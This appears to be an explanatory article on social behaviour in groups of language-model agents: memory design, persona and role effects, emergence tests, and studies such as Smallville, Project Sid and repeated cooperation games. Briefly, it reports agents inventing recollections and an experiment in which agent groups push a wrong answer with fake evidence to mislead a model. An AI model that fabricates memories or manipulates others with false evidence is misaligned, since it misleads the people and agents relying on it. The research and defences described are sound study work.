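# Social behaviour among language-model agents with lasting memory and roles

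## What are these agents, and when is their social behaviour emergent?

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly runs a large language model (a system trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next) so that it can take actions as well as give answers. The agent has instructions, a set of tools and some record of past events. Companies use such agents to write code, search records and serve customers. Researchers also put groups of them together in simulated towns, games and social networks, and watch how they treat each other. As in human groups, acquaintances form, news travels, habits spread, and some members gain better reputations than others. Much of the research concerns whether such patterns came out of the contact between agents or were in the model before any of them met, which is often hard to tell just by watching.

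### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Nothing inside the model changes in the process. A second piece of software, which they call the harness, turns the model into an agent. The harness assembles the prompt, sends it to the model, carries out whatever action the answer requests, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he thinks is now widely enough accepted to be useful.

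A tool is any operation the harness can perform on request, such as running code, searching the web or sending a message to another agent. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a small social network that shows the whole cycle. When an account's turn comes, the harness gives the model a description of the account's character, a recap of its recent writing and who replied, and a feed of other accounts' posts. The model can then ask to read a post in full, write a comment or publish a post of its own. The turn ends when the model writes something or has made six requests without writing. The next time the account acts, its recap includes any new replies. The accounts get information about one another only through the text the harness supplies.

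The context window limits how much text a model can handle in a single call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, explains that the window has to hold both the input and the output, and that the prompt lengthens as the conversation goes on. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and run out of room. Whatever the harness leaves out of the prompt has no effect on the next answer. An agent that quarrelled with a neighbour will therefore act as if the quarrel never happened once the quarrel drops out of the prompt, unless the harness saved a note of it outside the model and puts that note back in. This outside store is called persistent memory.

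### Model, role and persona

People often say "the agent" when they mean the underlying model, the role or the persona. The underlying model is the trained network that produces the agent's words and choices. One model can run a hundred agents at once, each with its own instructions and memory. A role is the position an agent holds in a group, such as treasurer, moderator or shopkeeper, along with the expectations attached to it. A persona is the character the agent displays, meaning its name, manner, values and self-description. Two moderators running on the same model can have different personas, one stern and one chatty.

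Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that a role label such as "caregiver" does not specify how an agent should resolve a trade-off or stay consistent from one day to the next. They want designers to write each role as a persona description with a stable core (traits, values, responsibilities) and a changing state (current priorities, how each relationship stands), and to update the changing state from memory kept outside the model. They offer no experiment to support this proposal. The division is still useful for agents that run for months, since other members can only recognise an agent if something about it stays the same.

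The underlying model also has its own tendencies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the view that a model after its first stage of training is a simulator, able to produce a physician or a Shakespearean villain as the context requires. Later training makes it favour one character, the helpful assistant, but leaves the others available. On this view, an agent with the persona of a ruthless trader is an assistant-leaning model playing a ruthless trader, and the assistant's tendencies still affect its behaviour. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, then compared each choice with what the same model did without the persona. In three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was already within what the persona would accept. Where it wasn't, the default was more cautious than the persona.

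Roytburg and Ippolito rotated one set of personas among models from different companies. From word use alone, they could identify the underlying model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because there were dozens of personas and only a handful of models, and 33% is 14 times chance. Both the model and the persona therefore affect an agent's word use, and the rest of the harness shapes its behaviour too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that complex social behaviour rarely comes from the model alone, and appears once designers add memory, planning and tools and put the agent among others.

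### Similarity, convention and norm

Copies of one model often do the same thing for no social reason. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models 12 open questions (name a city, a colour, a flower), 50 times each, in separate sessions with no shared memory. They also asked human volunteers the same questions. They measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two independent answers match. If one source gives answer *i* with probability pᵢ and another gives it with probability qᵢ, the rate is the sum of pᵢqᵢ over all answers.

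| What the instructions rewarded | Two copies of one model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Matching the other's answer | 72% | 31% |
| Differing from the other's answer | 27% | 4% |

None of these agents saw what another had done. Even so, pairs of different models asked only for a valid answer agreed 36% of the time on average. The models responded to the incentive, but they were far better than people at settling on the same answer and worse at giving different ones. One model, Gemma3-27B, matched its own copy 93% of the time even when only different answers earned the reward.

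A convention is a shared way of doing something that each person follows because the others do, like driving on the left. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) counts an actor as sensitive to convention if changing the precedents in its memory would change its behaviour. Researchers can test this in a language-model agent by editing its record of what the others did. If the agent behaves the same after the edit, it was following its own habit rather than a convention.

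A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, usually backed by approval or sanction, whereas a convention can survive on coordination alone. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also makes this distinction. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines norms more broadly. It counts a regularity as a norm if agents can affect one another, have something at stake and can reward or punish each other through it, and if similar groups could have settled on something else. By that definition, agents that earn points for using the same word as a partner already have a norm, because the partner loses points when the words don't match. By the narrower definition they have a convention, since no agent in the group holds that deviating is wrong.

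Whether agents have a stake in the outcome matters more than whether their behaviour is called emergent. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that emergence alone is easy to produce. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four rules, shapes travel across the board even though the cells have no interests. The paper argues that cooperation and sanction, by contrast, require parties who could do better by acting against the group, and that language-model agents have no such interest. Anagnou and Salge would accept only part of this argument. They think models have "emulated" stakes, habits of acting as though acceptance mattered, which they inherit from human text. They cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models tested conformed for the sake of acceptance,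 going along with their peers more when the ballot carried names than when it was secret.

The ballot result is an example of self-presentation, which means adjusting what one says or does to the impression it will make on an audience (the agents or people who will see it). Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how they treated you before, and indirect reciprocity means treating them according to how they are known to have treated others. Indirect reciprocity depends on reputation, which is what the members of a group believe, or have on record, about how someone behaves. Past dealings and reputations can affect what an agent does only if they reach its context window.

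### A working test of emergence

A pattern is emergent if it arises from interaction between agents and is neither written into their instructions nor already present in each agent alone. Establishing this in practice requires three checks.

1. Nobody instructed it. The prompts, personas and rules neither ask for the pattern nor hint at it.
2. A single agent does not show it when it faces the same situation without the others.
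3. It changes when the interaction goes. In a second run, with the messages between agents cut or replaced by fixed text, the pattern weakens, disappears or takes another form.

Watching a group of agents is not enough to establish that its behaviour is emergent. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that seeing a pattern does not identify the rule that produced it, and relies instead on measuring the effect of an intervention. With language models, emergence is also hard to distinguish from retrieval, as Van Duijn and colleagues point out. Agents that converge on a norm may have worked it out among themselves, or each may have retrieved it from what the model learned in training.

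A test of whether a behaviour depends on interaction needs a comparison group that has had no contact from the start. Anagnou and Salge note, following work on animal behaviour, that a regularity can outlast the social pressure that produced it, as when people keep to a rule that nobody enforces any more. A researcher who cuts off messages on day thirty may find the habit still in each agent's memory and wrongly conclude that contact never mattered. The test also requires some interaction to remove, which rules out the studies that *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises for telling a single model that "10 others chose A" and treating the answer as herd behaviour.

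Some researchers measure emergence. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measures how far an agent moves its stated opinion towards a neighbour's. If the agents do not move at all, any agreement among them came from something other than their influence on each other. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses information theory to test whether a set of agents has any structure beyond that of a collection of individuals. Both treat emergence as a matter of degree, which seems right.

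Suppose ten copies of one model share a chat room and all greet each other politely. Their instructions do not mention greetings, so the pattern passes the first check for emergence. But a single copy also replies with a polite greeting when a researcher gives it a bare message from a stranger, and so do ten copies that never meet and each receive a scripted message. The copies therefore share a habit that does not depend on their interaction and probably comes from training. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) report a real case in *Generative Agents*. One of their agents, Mei, kept greeting her husband formally and ending their conversations with "It was good talking to you as always". They attribute this to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests helpfully.

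Suppose that after two weeks all ten open with "Morning, harbour", a phrase that no isolated copy produces, while a second group of ten has settled on a different opening. The phrase passes all three checks, and it is a convention. If members also rebuke anyone who leaves it out, and that member then starts using it again, the group has a norm.

### The simulated town of 2023 and after

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers showed that cooperation, norms and shared vocabularies could arise among simple programs, but those programs followed hand-written rules and exchanged abstract signals. Park and colleagues built agents that used ordinary language. Their simulated town, Smallville, had 25 agents, all running on the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each agent began with a one-paragraph description of its identity, including its occupation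 and some relationships. John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom. As each agent went about its day, it retrieved relevant memories from a stored record of its experiences.

The researchers gave Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave Sam Moore a plan to run for mayor. After two simulated days, they interviewed every agent. Thirteen now knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy, up from one each, and the researchers traced each claim to a conversation in the agent's record. Isabella had spent the day before the party inviting guests and decorating the café with help from a friend, Maria. Of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from others, five came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest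 when asked but had made no plan to go.

The researchers also counted pairs of agents who knew of each other. Network density is the number of such pairs divided by the number possible, 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)) for |V| agents and |E| pairs. It rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The town's 25 agents form 300 possible pairs, so the number of pairs who knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 222. Knowing of someone is a weak form of relationship, and density does not measure liking or loyalty.

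The spread of the news was emergent by the three checks, though they were easy to meet here because news cannot travel without contact. The town's friendliness is less clearly emergent, because Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning had made their agents overly cooperative, and they did not rerun the town without conversations. They also warned that describing agents as doing things was shorthand and did not imply genuine agency.

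Later simulations grew quickly. Van Duijn and colleagues list Project Sid, with up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft, AgentSociety, with more than 10,000 in a simulated city, and OASIS, which can model up to a million social-media users by leaving most of them idle at any moment. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact. They hold that no system has yet combined all four. In their view, Smallville was too small, and its agents shared cooperative goals instead of having their own.

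Agents also interact outside the laboratory on open platforms such as Chirper and Moltbook, social networks whose accounts belong to agents. Groups there can mix models from several companies, and experiments have begun to do the same. *"Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?"* (2026) put different models together with two-line prompts and no assigned roles, to see whether they would take on different roles without being told to. Mixed groups make the test of emergence somewhat easier to apply, because agents on different models start out less alike. They still start out somewhat alike, as the 36% agreement between models that had never been in contact shows.

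## How does memory carry the past into the next encounter?

A record of a past favour or betrayal passes through several steps before it returns to an agent's context window, and information can drop out or change at each one. Designers handle these steps in quite different ways. In many experiments, agents that could see more of their past treated each other worse.

### From an event to a later choice

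In Smallville, a town simulated in 2023, Sam Moore met Latoya Williams in the park and learned that she was taking photographs for a project. When they met later, he asked how the project was going. A question like this depends on five steps in the system that Park and colleagues built.

1. The harness writes the event down as a sentence with a time attached, such as "Latoya is taking photographs for a project".
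2. Now and then the model compresses many such sentences into a few, for instance that Latoya cares about photography.
3. When Sam sees Latoya again, the harness searches his store for records that bear on her.
4. It places the best matches in the prompt, along with Sam's description, the time and what he can see.
5. The model writes Sam's next remark, and the harness stores the exchange as a new event.

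Retrieval could miss relevant memories. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy for mayor, but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. In Tom Moreno's case, the harness retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party but missed the record in which he heard about the party, so he knew what he had to do there but was unsure whether the party was happening.

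### Four ways to store the past

Smallville keeps everything in one list, the memory stream. Each record has a text, a creation time and the time of its last retrieval. To choose among the records, the harness gives each one a score:

score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the harness last retrieved the record, so it halves in a little under six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the record when it is written. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The system turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which approaches 1 as the meanings converge. The harness then rescales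 all three scores to between 0 and 1, applies the weights (the α's, which Park and colleagues all set to 1) and adds the highest-ranked records to the prompt until the space runs out.

Raw records alone led to poor social judgement. When a user asked Klaus Mueller, a student, to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely talked to. Park and colleagues therefore added reflections, general conclusions that the model draws from an agent's records. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness showed the model the agent's latest 100 records and asked it for the three questions they could best answer. The harness then retrieved records for each question and asked the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that supported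 it. The harness added the insights to the stream, where later retrievals and reflections could draw on them. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation platform that gives each agent three separate memory stores. An event log fills automatically, and the agent has to query it. The agent also writes and reads a diary in which it periodically summarises itself. A relationship store holds an entry for every other agent, with a label such as alliance or conflict, a level of trust and their latest dealings. An agent can therefore look up its existing view of someone it meets, whereas Smallville's agents have to form one afresh at each meeting by retrieving and summarising records.

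The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents on different companies' models share a group chat and each have a computer, leaves nearly all of this to the agents. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, explains that after every 40 actions the harness encourages an agent to note down whatever it wants to keep. The note goes at the end of the agent's memory file, and the agent starts a new session with only the file and the latest events. When the file gets too long, the agent must rewrite it more briefly. An agent can ask a search tool about something it has lost, and another model answers from the full transcript, but the agent will only ask if it realises something is missing. One agent dropped its Twitter account from its notes and never tweeted again. Coding agents now keep similar files. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a review of memory systems, counts these among the many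 forms of the principle that an agent manages its own memory.

Experiments with repeated games mostly use a much simpler memory, a short window of recent rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a plain list of the moves and payoffs from up to 80 of the most recent rounds, and nothing older. This kind of memory involves no rating, summarising or searching, which makes it unrealistic but lets an experimenter vary the amount of memory exactly.

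These designs differ most in when they determine what matters. The memory stream leaves much of that decision until the next encounter, when the situation can affect how memories are ranked. An agent that writes its own notes has to guess what a future session will need. A relationship label is also chosen in advance, and it is quick to read but easy to leave uncorrected.

### A retrieval with numbers

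Suppose Ben asks to borrow a cart from Ana, an agent whose memory stream holds three records about him. Twenty days ago, he betrayed her by selling goods he was looking after for her. Yesterday he lent her a ladder, and two hours ago he held a gate open for her. Her prompt has room for only two of these records. Assume that Ana refuses the loan if her prompt includes the betrayal and agrees if it doesn't.

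The Smallville decay factor gives raw recency values of 0.995⁴⁸⁰ = 0.09 for the betrayal, 0.995²⁵ = 0.88 for the ladder and 0.995² = 0.99 for the gate. In this example, their importance ratings are 9, 3 and 1, and their similarities to the current request are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60. Rescaling turns each value x into (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

| Record of Ben | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score, equal weights | Score, recency weight doubled |
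|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold Ana's goods (480 hours ago) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Lent a ladder (25 hours ago) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.13 | 3.01 |
| Held a gate open (2 hours ago) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With equal weights, the prompt contains Ana's memories of the ladder and the betrayal, and she refuses to lend the cart. When the recency weight is doubled, the memory of the gate replaces that of the betrayal, and she lends it. Her decision changes at a recency weight of 1.5. Ben's behaviour, the model and Ana's persona are the same in both cases. An observer who saw only the outcomes might well call Ana resentful in the first case and forgiving in the second.

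The formula also makes old grievances recent again, because it measures recency from a memory's last retrieval rather than from the event. Suppose Ana refused under equal weights, and Ben asks again 24 hours later. The betrayal and the ladder were last retrieved 24 hours ago, and the gate 26 hours ago. Leaving aside the new record of the refusal, the betrayal now has the highest recency score and the gate the lowest. Even with the recency weight doubled, the betrayal scores 3.50 and the gate 0. The difference is this large only because there are just three records, so rescaling stretches a two-hour gap to the full range. But in a store of any size, retrieving a memory makes it more likely to be retrieved again.

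### Tests that take memory away

To test their design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two simulated days, then generated the answers again with some or all of the memory blocked. A hundred people watched replays of the agents' lives and ranked the answers by how believable they were. On a scale built for ranking game players, the full system scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 with no access to the memory stream. Answers that paid human workers wrote in character scored about 23, which was not reliably different from the score for agents with no memory.

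The result helped to establish the design, but it shows little about social life. The judges rated single answers from individual agents, all running on an early ChatGPT model. Every version also drew on the same two days, which the agents had spent with their memories intact, so the experiment did not test how the town would have developed if the agents had forgotten each other every morning.

Newer experiments remove memory while a group is interacting, and the effect is sometimes small. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personalities played cooperation games with their neighbours in a network. Removing the history between two partners hardly changed the overall cooperation rate, which stayed near 49%. Removing information about the neighbourhood's overall behaviour cut cooperation from about 45% to about 25%. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) removed agents' reflections in a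 donation game, where a player can give up a small amount so that someone else gains more. Two strong reasoning models still cooperated almost all the time, but Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped giving entirely.

In both these experiments, agents could still learn about past conduct from another source, either the neighbourhood's behaviour or the messages agents had passed around. An agent's private record matters less when the group's knowledge can replace it.

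### Summaries, inventions and labels

Summaries usually keep an agent's conclusions but drop its doubts. Kozobarich followed the AI Village as an outside observer and describes this process in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. During a session, an agent that doubts a claim can check its action log. After a few rounds of summarising, only a line such as "that issue has been resolved" remains, and the agent takes it as given in the next session. One agent said, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." Because the Village is a field site rather than an experiment, these cases show that the error occurs but not how often.

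Some of what agents recall never happened. In Smallville, Isabella Rodriguez knew that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which they had never discussed. Another agent said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail from the model's training rather than the town. Outright invention was rare. When Park and colleagues asked agents whom they knew, 6 of the 453 answers were false. But once an agent says an invented detail aloud, other agents can store it as something they heard. Village agents once spent a day searching for a document that had never existed, and afterwards took their logs of the search as evidence that it did.

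*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a false memory survives being summarised. The researchers put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to 13 models. They first asked each model alone, then exposed it to a group of agents that agreed on a wrong answer and offered fake evidence for it. In one version, the model answered straight away. In another, it condensed the discussion into a short summary of conclusions, then answered in a new session with only that summary to go on. The researchers counted how many answers changed from right to wrong.

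For 12 of the 13 models, the summary weakened the group's influence. GPT-4o lost 46% of its correct answers in the discussion and 37% when working from the summary. GPT-5 lost 27% and 3%, so most of its false beliefs did not last. The exception was the small Llama3.1-8B, whose losses rose from 62% to 85%. Ten models still lost more than 30% of their correct answers when working from the summary. These figures come from groups of agents without assigned roles. Xu and colleagues also tested groups with scripted roles, such as an authority who endorses the error, but their long-term figures for GPT-5 in that condition are inconsistent. The model reportedly got 39% of all questions wrong, although it got only 18% wrong alone and lost under 2% of its correct answers.

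The group in this experiment lied on purpose. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) also studies deliberate falsehoods, specifically fabricated claims planted in a network of agents with memory. As defences, Xu and colleagues told agents to hold on to what they already knew and to scrutinise their sources, and they also trained a model to resist. These measures cut the effect by 74% on average.

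Another problem is that labels can produce the evidence that supports them. For example, an agent whose relationship store lists a colleague under "conflict" may read the label before their next meeting and be curt. If the colleague is curt in return, the harness logs the reply and the label looks justified. Social psychologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the Village, a technical fault got one agent voted out of a game. The organisers explained the fault the next day, but another agent still recorded the episode as "falsely claiming platform issues". Labels can also affect behaviour before agents have any history together. In *NetworkGames*, agents without a personality of their own acted on the stereotype associated with an opponent's personality type when they could see that type.

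### The memory curse

The most detailed evidence of self-confirming records comes from Liu and colleagues, who varied only how far back agents could see. They tested seven open models in four games where each player gains by defecting, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 200 points each, two defectors get 100 each, and a lone defector gets 300 while the partner gets nothing. In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to put a point into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. The trust game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but with unequal payoffs for the two sides. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a sum from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower one takes a bonus from the other.

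Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers instructed them to maximise their long-run total and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The copies reasoned in writing before each move. They could see 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 past rounds, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The table gives the share of cooperative moves for some of these combinations.

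| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 4% | 83% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation decays as the history lengthens, and 10 as immune. The declines among the 18 vary widely in size. Mistral-7B in the trust game is counted as cursed, though its cooperation fell by only three percentage points between 2 and 80 rounds. Susceptibility can also vary within a single model, as the two rows for GPT-OSS-120B show. Still, several models had very large falls in cooperation.

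The proposed explanation is that a long memory locks players into retaliation. One player defects, perhaps by chance, and the other retaliates. With a two-round window, both moves soon disappear and the players can start afresh. With an 80-round window, they stay in view for a long time, along with every further retaliation. Long windows are also more likely to contain accidental defections. If a well-meaning player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, a two-round record of its play contains a mistake 2% of the time, and an 80-round record 55% of the time. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B played against a second copy of itself, and both copies saw the same record. Its written reasoning is consistent with the proposed explanation. With two rounds in view, it chose to try cooperating to break a cycle of defection. With 80, it wrote that the other player always defected and that there was no reason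 to change.

Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the history's length from that of its content by keeping 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 10% to 84% for Gemma-3-12B, but only from 3% to 36% for GPT-OSS-20B. The low cooperation was therefore due mainly to what the prompts contained rather than their length.

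The explanation based on reasoning style is weaker. Liu and colleagues counted words in 378,000 pieces of written reasoning and found that longer histories went with less talk of cooperation, while talk of risk and betrayal stayed about level. Immune combinations used more "forward-looking" language, but the list of forward-looking terms includes phrases about maintaining and continuing cooperation, so cooperators would be expected to use them more. Making the models answer without written reasoning often reduced the decline, most of all for Llama-3.3-70B, which then always cooperated in the trust game with 80 rounds in view. However, for each model, that comparison uses the game in which reasoning did the most harm. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and hardly ever without it.

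To test the cause, Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B extra training on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in its training. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning, not the move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. If so, it would do very well against copies of itself but be easy for other players to exploit.

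### When more memory helps

A little memory usually helps a great deal compared with none. An agent that cannot see the past cannot reward or punish others for what they did. In the trust game, six of the seven models cooperated less than 6% of the time when they had no history.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space, where the agents could move around and play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. With no history, the agents cooperated 90% of the time and gathered in stable clusters. Cooperation dropped to 26% when they could see their last encounter with each neighbour, and to 8% when they could see the last three. At that point, most agents wandered alone and defected.

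The two results conflict less than they seem to. Agents with "no memory" on the plane could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so they had roughly the same information as a player with one round of history in the repeated games. The simulation also flipped 3% of all moves at random, which added defections to the records that agents had not chosen. Much of the collapse also depended on the agents' personalities. Each agent had a random personality profile, and some profiles were disagreeable or anxious. When the researchers left the profiles out, cooperation with three remembered encounters was 51% instead of 8%. The decline remained, though this result comes from three runs instead of ten.

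A long memory can lead to more cooperation than a short one if the remembered rounds are friendly. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 51% of the time with a true record of two rounds. It cooperated 97% of the time when 78 invented friendly rounds preceded a true record of the same length. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout-17B showed the same pattern. Shortening the memory therefore helped less than filling it with friendly rounds. Real partners can't rely on an invented past, but the comparison suggests that early encounters matter a lot when agents remember them for a long time.

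Cooperation also depends on whether one agent remembers more than the other. Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw two past rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less than its partner in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points, so the agent with the shorter memory kept offering trust to its own disadvantage.

These findings all concern memories that were bare lists of moves. The lists could not include an apology, an explanation or a third party's account, and the agents could not choose what to keep. Liu and colleagues suggest trying selective forgetting, summaries and better retrieval next. The effect of a summary will depend on what it keeps. The same 80 rounds could be summarised as "defected in round 12, apologised, reliable since" or as "has defected before", and the agent's next decision might well depend on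 which one it wrote down.

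## Does role, model or company shape an agent's conduct most?

An agent's conduct can depend on its role, its underlying model and its company, meaning the other agents it lives among. The effects of these three are hard to separate because most simulations change two of them at once. Experiments that begin with identical agents avoid part of the problem, since any differences that appear can't come from the role or the model.

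### How identical agents drift apart

Copies of one model tend to give the same answers, but three things can make them differ. The harness may give each agent different information, such as its location. The model's output is also partly random, so two copies can answer the same prompt differently. Agents may also receive different messages, which is the only one of the three that requires other agents. Any small difference that enters an agent's memory returns in its next prompt, where it can grow.

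Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, placed ten agents on an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares. All ten ran on Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. They had no task or personality, started without memories, and differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, each agent wrote a message that reached everyone within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation that served as its only memory, and then moved one square or stayed where it was.

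In the first step, Agent 0 used the hashtags "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition". Its neighbour Agent 1 began using them too, as did Agent 8 after it joined the pair. The hashtags lasted until step 34. One cluster of agents also began to mention a cave and a hill, and another treasure and trees, none of which existed on the grid. Takata and colleagues describe the shared hashtags as a kind of social norm. That seems too strong, since they report no agent objecting when another left a hashtag out, and language models readily repeat text in their prompts.

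To measure how the agents differed, Takata and colleagues converted every message and memory into an embedding and plotted the results on a map where similar texts lie close together. The messages formed a few groups, while the memories stayed spread out. They also gave each agent a 93-question Myers–Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types, before and after the run. Nine agents began as INFJ and one as INTJ. By the end there were five types, including four ISTJ ("inspector") agents and three ENTJ ("commander") agents. The researchers suggest that the agents may have taken on the roles of followers and leaders.

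The personality test is weak evidence for that. On three of its four scales, the agents started close to the 50% dividing line, so changing a few answers could change an agent's type. The researchers also did ten runs in which messages reached nobody. ENTJ was the most common final type there too, so agents could move away from INFJ without any contact. But the runs in which messages were delivered produced more types, and hashtags survived longer in them.

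Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, extended the design to 20 agents on GPT-4o, with a bar in the middle of the grid and 1,000 steps. The setting comes from a 1994 puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which everyone would like to go to a bar but nobody enjoys it when it is crowded. In the simulation, the bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The harness showed agents in the bar whether it was comfortable, but did not instruct any agent to go there or to avoid crowds.

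Most agents still went to the bar, and attendance over ten runs settled slightly above 12. Agents inside chose to stay in 76.5% of their moves when there was room and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those who stayed after the bar filled up had usually been there longer than those who left. In one run, "#collaboration" and "#positivity" appeared in a single group after step 900 and then spread to the other groups. Across the ten runs, departures from the bar fell around the time the first hashtag appeared, but they had begun falling several steps earlier, so the hashtag cannot have started the decline.

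One agent also seemed to acquire a social role. When the bar was crowded, Agent 18 would leave and announce that it was making space for others. Takata and colleagues say that this altruistic role arose from interaction, but they describe a single agent in a single run and did not test whether Agent 18 would have left without receiving messages. What agents said depended mostly on where they were. They invited others along on the way to the bar, talked about waiting for friends outside it, and expressed excitement inside it, and the same agent could do all three in turn.

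As a control, the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library" and changed nothing else. In the bar version, agents gathered into groups before the place filled up. In the library version, they mostly went in alone, and the word "together" largely disappeared from their messages. The agents could communicate in the same way in both versions, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about bars and libraries. Contact may have affected who gathered with whom, but the tendency to gather depended on training.

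### A division of labour, and three campaigners

Agents that can see what others are doing are more likely to divide up work. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) put 30 agents in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality, knew the same locations and shared the goal of surviving and building an efficient community. Every five to ten seconds, the harness gave each agent a summary of what the others were doing and the option to change its subgoal. Afterwards, GPT-4o labelled each agent's role from its subgoals, taken in sets of five.

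The labels included farmer, miner, guard, engineer and blacksmith. Most agents kept their label and acted accordingly, so farmers gathered seeds and guards crafted fences. When the researchers changed the common goal to building a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists, and in an artistic village some became curators and collectors.

Ahn and colleagues measured the variety of roles with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents in role *i*. Entropy is zero if every agent has the same role and highest if agents are spread evenly across roles. With natural logarithms, 30 agents divided equally among six roles have an entropy of 1.79, while 25 farmers and one agent in each of the other five roles have an entropy of 0.72. When the researchers removed the module that builds profiles of other agents, the roles became more alike and no longer lasted.

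This is better evidence of emergence than the personality test, because the variety depended on information about others and agents had no instruction to avoid a job that another agent was doing. The stability of the roles is weaker evidence, because the prompt instructed agents to keep the same subgoal unless they had finished it or didn't have one. It also forbade them to become builders. The number of roles also depends on how the agents were labelled. One agent labelled an engineer was planning an automated farm, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that it could equally have been labelled a farmer.

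The same researchers also tested the effect of company more directly, in a village where 25 agents had to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest at each tax collection. Three other agents campaigned for lower tax rates in four runs and for higher rates in another four, while the villagers stayed the same.

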